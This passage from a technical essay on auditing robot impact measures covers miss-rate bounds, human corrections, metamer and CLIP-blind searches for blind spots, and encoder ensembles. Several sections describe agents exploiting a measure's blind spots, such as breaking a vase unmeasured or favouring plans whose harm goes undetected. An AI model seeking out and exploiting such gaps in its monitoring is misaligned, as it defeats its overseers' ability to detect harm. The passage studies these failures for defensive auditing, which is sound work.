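On balanced pairs, the same encoders scored between 0.44 and 0.82, where 0.5 is chance, and the guard's own encoder scored close to 0.5. The unbalanced result is still useful because the real rewrites that the guard must handle have the same pattern. The balanced result shows whether a better encoder could help.

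In images, a broken vase may change a dozen pixels, while dimmer lighting may change all of them. A balanced test set would also include small harmless changes, such as a slightly moved cushion, and large consequential ones, such as a fallen bookcase.

Frias also tried to repair the guard by accounting for the overlap in wording. Frias fitted the repair on the balanced pairs and tested it on the 56 harmful and 15 faithful rewrites, which came from two authoring sessions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of harmful pairs caught and the share of harmless pairs passed, was 75% on the rewrites from one session but 53%, barely better than guessing, on those from the other. Testing on pairs from one source can therefore make a repair look much better than it is.

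Software can write some of the text pairs, but someone still has to decide which changes in meaning matter. Li and colleagues' method converts a sentence into a graph of its meaning, alters one part, generates a new sentence from the graph, and uses another model to check that the meaning changed as intended.

### An audit with 300 pairs

Suppose a team audits an impact measure for an office robot that can also manage files. The team prepares 100 pairs with a broken object, 100 with a deleted file, 100 with revoked access and 600 with only harmless differences. It sets the alarm threshold beforehand, using other pairs. The measure flags all 300 consequential pairs and 12 of the harmless ones, a false alarm rate of 2%.

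No misses in 300 does not mean a miss rate of zero. If the true rate is m, the chance of seeing no miss in 300 independent pairs is (1 − m)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1% for pairs drawn the way these were. For deleted files alone there are only 100 pairs, so the bound is about 3%. If the 300 pairs came from 30 offices, and the office largely determined whether the measure worked, the evidence would be closer to 30 independent tests, with a bound of about 10%. By the same arithmetic, the false-alarm rate of Frias's guard could be as high as 18%, even if its 15 faithful rewrites count as independent.

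The bound does not cover kinds of change that the team left out of the audit. If 5% of the harm in real offices comes from leaving a door unlocked, and the measure never detects an unlocked door, the overall miss rate is at least 5% whatever the audit found. An agent trained against the measure may also favour plans whose harm the measure misses, so harm could go undetected more often in use than in a random sample.

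The 2% false-alarm rate may be a bigger practical problem. If the robot makes 1,000 harmless changes a day and one consequential change, the team will get about 20 false alarms for each real one.

### Comparing with exact values

In a small environment, researchers can skip the sampling and calculate the right answer for every state, as Song and colleagues did when they checked EELMA on a grid. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) does this for a rolling ball. It renders an image of the ball at each legal position, measures the distance between that image's embedding and the goal's, and compares it with the length of the shortest legal path. The embedding distance was often informative near the goal. Farther away, it could be too small for a position that looked similar to the goal but lay behind a wall. Errors in the world model's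 predictions cannot explain the mismatch, because every image shows a real position.

The known values used to test an embedding have to suit the task. Distances between Singh's decoded positions had a correlation of 0.99 with straight-line distance. A network trained to estimate how many steps apart two states were had a correlation of only 0.82, but planning with it reached 98% of the distant goals, compared with 88% for decoded positions. The network had learned that crossing the wall takes longer, which straight-line distance leaves out. On the weights that LeWorldModel's developers released, however, the network reached 34% and decoded positions reached 70%. Singh attributes this reversal to that model's less accurate predictions, which the network handled badly.

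A high overall correlation can also hide the difference an audit is looking for. Suppose the robot can stand in ten places in a row, one step apart, and the embedding represents each state as (p, 0.01v) instead of the full description (p, v). Over all pairs of states, straight-line distances in the embedding have a correlation of 0.996 with those between the full descriptions, even though breaking the vase moves the embedding only a hundredth as far as it should. The audit therefore needs to group errors by the variable that changed.

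Exact comparisons provide less evidence about large environments. If the developers retrain the encoder for a kitchen, good results on a grid are evidence that the method works, but not that the new embedding does.

### Corrections a robot cannot explain

The people a robot works with can reveal a missing feature without naming it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a person who keeps pushing a robot's arm down because they want cups to stay close to the table. If the robot's features don't include height above the table, none of its hypotheses about what the person wants will explain the pushes well.

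Their method detects this by estimating how closely the person's behaviour fits the hypotheses. A hypothesis θ gives each human input u a cost C_θ(u), and the robot assumes that

P(u | θ, β) ∝ e^(−βC_θ(u))

When β is 0, the input looks random, and a large β means the person reliably chooses what is best under θ. Most methods fix β in advance, but this one estimates it together with θ. A low β for every θ is a sign that something is missing.

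Suppose a person guides the robot around the vase on all ten crossings, and the robot's only feature is travel time. If all its hypotheses are that people want shorter trips, each makes the detour no more than 50% likely. The best fit is β = 0, which gives ten detours a probability of about 0.001, so the robot has good reason to doubt its features.

For a physical push, the robot can compare the effort the person used with the smallest push u\* that would have changed its features by the same amount. Lourenço, Bobu and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations in Correctional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the estimate as

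β̂ = k / (2λ(‖u‖² − ‖u\*‖²))

where k is the number of dimensions of the action and λ is the weight people put on effort. If much of the push changed nothing that the robot's features record, the difference is large and the confidence is low.

Low confidence can also mean that the robot has the right feature but learned it badly. In an example from Lourenço and colleagues, a robot has learned to keep coffee away from a laptop, but only with the laptop in one place. When the laptop moves, the robot carries the cup over it and a person pushes the arm aside. To diagnose the problem, the robot shifts the original and corrected paths to where the laptop used to be. There, the correction lowers the laptop feature from 20.13 to 18.6 and leaves the vase feature at 0, so the laptop feature explains the push. The robot then moves that feature to the laptop's new position. If no feature had explained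 the push, the robot would have asked the person to teach it a new one. The method assumes that each correction concerns only one feature, and the researchers tested it only in simulation.

The diagnosis fails when a wrong feature fits the data. If the robot's hypotheses include a liking for slow crossings, that explains all ten detours with high confidence, and nothing suggests that a feature is missing. Bobu and Peng (2022), in *Aligning Robot Representations with Humans*, call this feature confusion and expect it especially when the representation is highly expressive. A richer embedding can therefore make a missing feature harder to detect. They propose more varied input, since a wrong hypothesis that fits one correction is unlikely to fit them all. Here, one crossing with no vase in the room would help, because the person would let the robot go straight across.

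It is also hard to tell whether a correction reflects a missing feature or a clumsy push, particularly when the robot has received only a few corrections. Someone has to notice a problem before they can correct it. People will push a robot away from a vase they can see, but may not know for months that it has deleted a file.

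## Searching for differences nobody listed

General impact measures were meant to avoid the need to list every kind of damage, which nobody can do. Testing an embedding against a list of known differences brings that problem back. An embedding can pass every test on the list and still give a locked door and an unlocked one the same vector if the list doesn't include locks.

A search looks for pairs of inputs that differ but have nearly the same vector, and people then decide whether the differences matter. Nobody has to think of a difference like the unlocked door in advance, but someone still has to recognise it as a problem when the search finds it.

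### Changing an input without changing its vector

If auditors have access to the encoder's weights, they can search for aliased inputs directly. Let x₀ be an image of the room with the vase intact. The search starts from another image x and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to reduce

‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖² − λ·D(x, x₀)

where D measures how much the two images differ and λ ≥ 0 controls how hard the search pushes them apart. The encoder itself stays fixed. In the vase room with φ(p, v) = p, a search over the four states that starts from (0, 0) would return (0, 1), the same position with the vase broken.

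Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues constructed such inputs exactly in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They built an image classifier that turns each picture into a list of numbers from which it can recover the picture perfectly. To classify the picture, it uses only 1,000 of these numbers, one for each category. They combined the 1,000 numbers from one picture with the remaining numbers from another, then ran the network backwards. The resulting image had the same 1,000 outputs as the first picture but looked like the second.

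They call this *excessive invariance*, meaning that the output stays the same although a person would say that the content has changed. The classifier was about as accurate as several ordinary networks of its time, and a gradual search produced the same failure in one of those, ResNet152. Some aliasing is unavoidable when a network reduces a picture to 1,000 numbers, but these aliased images looked almost natural and showed completely different things.

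Jacobsen and colleagues blame the training objective, which rewards a classifier for using enough evidence to name the category but not for using all of it. They trained a classifier to distinguish points on two spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 10. It sorted the points with 100% accuracy, yet the researchers could move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output. A second classifier, trained on the numbers that the first one didn't use, did not have this weakness, so the network had kept the missing information.

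### Images that only one network recognises

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023), Feather, Leclerc and colleagues used a gradual search to compare networks with people. A *metamer* is an input that differs physically from another but produces the same response. To make one, they recorded a network's activity at a chosen stage for a natural image, then gradually adjusted random noise until it produced almost the same activity. They did not push the two images apart, so λ was 0 in the formula above.

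A metamer counted only if the network's response to it matched the response to the original far better than responses to random pairs of images matched each other, and if the network put the metamer and the original in the same category. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories. For all ten image networks in the main experiments, people recognised metamers from early stages but did little better than chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise. Two speech networks gave similar results when people had to pick the right word out of 793. Metamers from networks trained without category labels were no easier to recognise.

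Training a network on images with small changes designed to fool it made its metamers easier to recognise, though never as easy as natural images. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports an apparently opposite effect, in which classifiers trained to resist small changes were more likely to miss small changes that altered what the image showed. The two findings are compatible because the search for metamers starts from noise, while the other search stays close to a real image. An auditor who searched only from noise might conclude that this training had reduced the blind spots, when it had made some of them worse.

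The search method also affects which inputs are found. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) describes a gradient-free search that produces images much further from the original than metamers are. When the search was run on standard networks, other networks recognised its late-stage images far more often than they recognised metamers. Noise is therefore only one kind of aliased input, and a search that returns only noise may have missed more natural examples.

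A noise image proves that the encoder aliases something, but a robot couldn't make a room look like noise. Auditors can make the search more realistic by adjusting the positions and conditions of objects in a simulator instead of pixels. The same basic technique can be used on inputs other than images and sounds. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) applies it to networks that take graphs as input. Text needs some adaptation because a search can't change a word by a tiny amount.

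### Comparing two encoders on real images

Another way to avoid unnatural inputs is to search real photographs with two encoders. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) did this with CLIP, which learns from images and captions, and DINOv2, which learns from images alone. The researchers kept pairs of photographs with a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP and below 0.6 in DINOv2. They called these *CLIP-blind pairs*, looked through them for visible differences, and wrote 300 questions, such as which way a dog was facing, about 150 of them. People answered 95.7% of the questions correctly.

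The researchers then had GPT-4 group the questions into nine patterns, including orientation, counting, viewpoint and an object's condition. A search can thus add entries to a checklist. They also collected 15 pairs for each pattern to test whether encoders could match two images to two captions. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Encoder | Parameters | All patterns | Condition | Orientation |
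|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 428 million | 19.3% | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| SigLIP | 877 million | 37.8% | 53.3% | 26.7% |
| DFN | 986 million | 39.3% | 73.3% | 20.0% |
| EVA02 | 5 billion | 33.3% | 66.7% | 13.3% |

The newer encoders improved most on an object's condition, the pattern closest to a broken vase. They stayed near or below chance on orientation, but each pattern has only 15 pairs, so one pair changes a score by nearly seven points.

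This table can't rank the encoders by how many blind spots they have. As *un²CLIP* (2025) notes, the researchers chose the pairs to expose blind spots in the original CLIP, so CLIP's low score is partly a result of that choice. SigLIP may do better on these pairs and still have many blind spots of its own, which would take a separate search to find.

The choice of comparison encoder also limits the search. *Data or Language Supervision* (2025) searched for differences between CLIP and DINO in both directions. CLIP grouped images by their objects and written words, while DINO was more sensitive to colour schemes and less sensitive to changes of orientation. An audit that used an encoder like DINO for comparison could therefore miss that an object had been turned round.

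Inspecting pairs one by one is also slow. *KODA* (2026) automates part of the work by looking for groups of images that cluster together in one embedding but not in another. *Towards an Explainable Comparison and Alignment of Feature Embeddings* (2025) uses a similar method, including on 10,000 generated sentences. Sentences in the main clusters of each text embedding did not cluster well in the other, which suggests the two embeddings emphasised different aspects of the sentences.

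### A small distance is not always lost information

The paper that introduced the CLIP-blind pairs suggested that CLIP's encoder missed those details. *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (Li, Koh and Du, 2024) tested this with LLaVA-1.5, a language model that reads images through the same CLIP encoder, kept frozen. The table gives the share of pairs that each system matched correctly.

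| Test | CLIP's similarity score | LLaVA-1.5 | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original blind pairs | 14.0% | 36.0% | 25% |
| The balanced set with nine patterns | 20.7% | 49.6% | 25% |
| Whether one object is left or right of another | 1.9% | 93.2% | 25% |

The encoder must have kept much of the missing information, because LLaVA-1.5 had no other source for it. CLIP's encoder produces one summary vector for the whole image and 576 vectors for small patches. CLIP's similarity score uses only the summary vector, while LLaVA-1.5 uses the patch vectors. When the researchers retrained a version of LLaVA-1.5 on the summary vector alone, its accuracy on left and right fell from 68.9% to 8.7%.

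An impact measure that compares summary vectors would still miss these differences. Its designers might be able to fix that by comparing the patch vectors instead, without training a new encoder. But the measure would probably become more sensitive to camera movement, since even a slight movement shifts objects from one patch to another.

### How newer encoders and models do

Later attempts to repair CLIP have had mixed results on the blind pairs. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained CLIP's embeddings to resemble DINOv2's and gained only two to three percentage points. In *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026), Wang, Li and colleagues also used DINOv2 and reached 24.2%, compared with 19.0% for a rival method. They acknowledge that methods using an image generator do better on fine detail.

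Those methods train CLIP so that a generator can rebuild the picture from its features. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding Diffusion-based Reconstruction with Contrastive Signals for Balanced Visual Representation*, found that this can conflict with keeping categories apart. When they added the two objectives together, these pushed the embedding in conflicting directions in 86.3% of training steps. They avoided the conflict by applying the category objective to the rebuilt images instead.

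Complete models have improved much more. In the original test, only GPT-4V and Gemini beat guessing, and GPT-4V was still more than 50 points behind people. In *AMVICC*, Basappa, Goel and colleagues (2026) gave the same pairs to 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Averaged over the nine patterns, the models answered both questions correctly for 64.2% of pairs, ranging from 39.7% for Grok 4 to 84.2% for Llama 3.2 90B. The pairs have been public since 2024, so some of these models may have trained on them.

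Results on newer questions depend heavily on how researchers choose the questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people but that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models in late 2026 answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer four variants of a question correctly four times each, the five averaged 85.8%. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all 18 models tested. *HumanSightBench* (2026) contains 2,876 visual questions, also chosen to be easy for people and hard for models. The best of the eight models tested on it answered 65.6% correctly within three tries.

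Simple visual errors have therefore become rarer but have not disappeared, though not all of them need come from the encoder.

### Training an agent to find what the measure misses

A collection of photographs may contain nothing like the place where a robot will work. Auditors can instead train an agent in a simulator, where every state it reaches is one that its actions can cause. The simulator also stores the full state, so they can record changes without using the embedding. The audit has four steps:

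1. Choose a measure of change, D, that uses the simulator's full state, such as the number of objects that differ from the baseline.
2. Train an agent to maximise D − λM, where M is the impact measured through φ.
3. Collect the runs in which D is high and M is low.
4. Ask people which of the changes in those runs matter.

In the vase room with φ(p, v) = p, the agent would learn to walk through the vase and then come back. It ends at (0, 1), where the vase is broken but the measured impact is zero.

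Somebody still has to choose D, and so decide what counts as a change, but counting too much does less harm in an audit than in a penalty. If D includes the 100 specks of dust, the agent may spend its time stirring up dust, and the auditors will lose an afternoon watching it. They can then remove the dust from D and train the agent again. A penalty that counted the dust would stop the robot from working at all.

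Auditors can also train an agent on its ordinary task with the penalty switched on. This searches less thoroughly, but it shows which blind spots the agent would have an incentive to exploit, since the penalty itself can push an agent towards plans whose harm goes unmeasured.

The clearest published examples come from learned rewards. Researchers train a model to increase the learned reward, keep a separate score out of the training, and look for cases where the reward rises while the other score falls. This is how they found that the DINO-based reward harmed reproduced tables. An audit of an embedding would work in the same way, although that was not the researchers' aim. If another model produces the separate score, that score also needs checking, because the model can have blind spots too.

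SafeLife already has the parts needed to audit an impact measure this way, because its side-effect score does not depend on the encoder behind the AUP penalty. Turner and colleagues rewarded their agents for completing tasks, so the agents had no particular incentive to find damage that the penalty missed. An agent rewarded for causing such damage would be a much harder test of the penalty.

If the audit finds nothing, the audit agent may not have been skilled enough to find an exploit that a robot with more training or better planning would find. The simulator may also leave out relevant details, such as door locks, so that the agent has no way to leave a door unlocked.

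### Blind spots that encoders share

Comparing two encoders cannot reveal a difference that both of them drop. If one embedding keeps only position and the other keeps position and wall colour, the comparison will find a change in wall colour but never a change to the vase. A second encoder therefore helps less the more often it drops the same differences as the first.

Feather and colleagues' results are encouraging on this point, because other networks generally failed to recognise late-stage metamers made for a standard image network. This suggests that they did not share many of its blind spots. How well people recognised a set of metamers also correlated closely with how well the other networks did. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) made images that matched several networks at once, switching between networks every few steps. Even when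 these images matched late stages, they could look natural and recognisable, unlike those made for a single network. Matching all the networks evidently ruled out many of the strange images that would have matched just one.

Results on real scenes are less encouraging. In *Same Space or Not*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used sets of four views of a room, one of them from an edited version where, for example, two objects had swapped places. For each of 17 encoders, including versions of CLIP and DINOv2, they picked the view whose embedding was least similar to the other three. The encoders scored between 16.9% and 21.7%, below the 25% expected from guessing, while people scored 83.3%. When the edit swapped two objects, the encoders scored 5.0% to 9.9% and people scored 97%.

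The researchers had deliberately included unchanged views that looked unusual, which helps explain why the scores fell below 25%. The result shows that a change of viewpoint can outweigh swapped objects in all 17 embeddings, so an impact measure for a robot with a moving camera could have the same problem whichever embedding it used. Every encoder may still have given the original and edited rooms different vectors.

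Some evidence suggests that different models' weaknesses partly overlap. *AnchorScore* (2026) compared CLIP with language models that read images and found that both tended to struggle with the same categories. In a test with eight categories of teacher behaviour, however, the pairs of categories that CLIP confused did not predict which pairs the other models would confuse. Eight categories make only 28 pairs, so the test could have missed a moderate relationship. Basappa and colleagues found that most of the models they tested had trouble with counting and relative position, while only Grok 4 fell below their threshold on colour.

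Adding encoders cannot recover a difference that the sensors missed. An audit in a simulator can at least reveal that they missed it, because the simulator's record of the vase doesn't come from the robot's camera.

### Using several encoders

Designers can build the comparison into the measure by using several dissimilar encoders and counting the largest change that any of them registers:

M(s, s′) = max over k of ‖φₖ(s) − φₖ(s′)‖ / cₖ

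Here cₖ is the distance that encoder k typically registers when the robot does its task carefully. Scaling by cₖ is essential. Suppose one encoder records only the robot's position and another only the state of the vase. Crossing the room changes the first vector by 1 on either route, and breaking the vase changes the second by 1, so without scaling the largest change is 1 whether or not the vase breaks. If careful crossings change the first vector by 1 and the second by 0.05, from noise alone, the largest scaled change is 20 if the robot breaks the vase and about 1 if it walks round it.

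Averaging the encoders would weaken the signal, since a breakage that only one encoder in ten detects would count for a tenth as much. Concatenating their vectors does not always add much either. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) concatenated CLIP and DINOv3 embeddings to compare image-editing methods, and the gaps between the methods grew but their ranking stayed the same.

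Mixing features inside a model can also have side effects. In the CLIP-blind experiments, an early version of LLaVA answered 5.5% of the pairs correctly. Adding DINOv2 features to the CLIP features, in a blend that was 75% DINOv2, raised this to 18.7% but lowered the model's instruction-following score from 81.8 to 75.8. Interleaving the two sets of features instead raised accuracy to 16.7%, with an instruction-following score of 82.8. Interleaving improved the newer LLaVA-1.5's accuracy by only 3.3 points.

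Taking the largest change across encoders helps less when the encoders miss the same changes. If five encoders each miss 10% of harmful changes independently, all five miss the same change only 0.001% of the time. If half of each encoder's misses are shared by all five, the combined miss rate is at least 5%, however many similar encoders the designers add. Using more encoders also raises the number of false alarms. Five independent encoders, each with a 2% false-alarm rate, would together flag 9.6% of harmless changes, so the office robot from the earlier audit would produce about 96 false alarms a day instead of 20.

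### Keeping raw logs and repeating the search

Developers can also keep the original camera frames, file operations and door readings alongside the embeddings. If someone later discovers that φ leaves out whether a door is unlocked, they can check the logs to see how often the robot left one unlocked. Logs don't prevent the damage, and they can contain a lot of private information. They also need to be stored where the agent can't change them.

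A log can preserve information that a model would have trouble inferring from images. In Cao and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra Pro was given detailed instructions for comparing views and found 20% of those in which an object had moved. When it was also given the exact camera positions, it found 70%. The test included only 20 questions of this kind, but a robot can usually record its camera's position easily.

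Even with extra encoders and logs, an embedding needs a new audit after retraining, because a small change in training can alter it substantially. When Wang and colleagues retrained CLIP on the same images and captions with a single setting changed, its average accuracy on 12 classification tests fell from 61.8% to 57.9% or rose to 62.9%, depending on the change. Complete models can also improve unevenly. In Cao and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.6 Flash was better than Gemini 3.5 Flash at spotting moved objects and mirrored rooms but worse at the other four kinds of edit.

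Old test pairs can show whether a known blind spot has come back, as long as the developers have not trained the encoder on them. They are much less useful for finding new blind spots, because they were chosen to expose blind spots in an encoder that is no longer in use.
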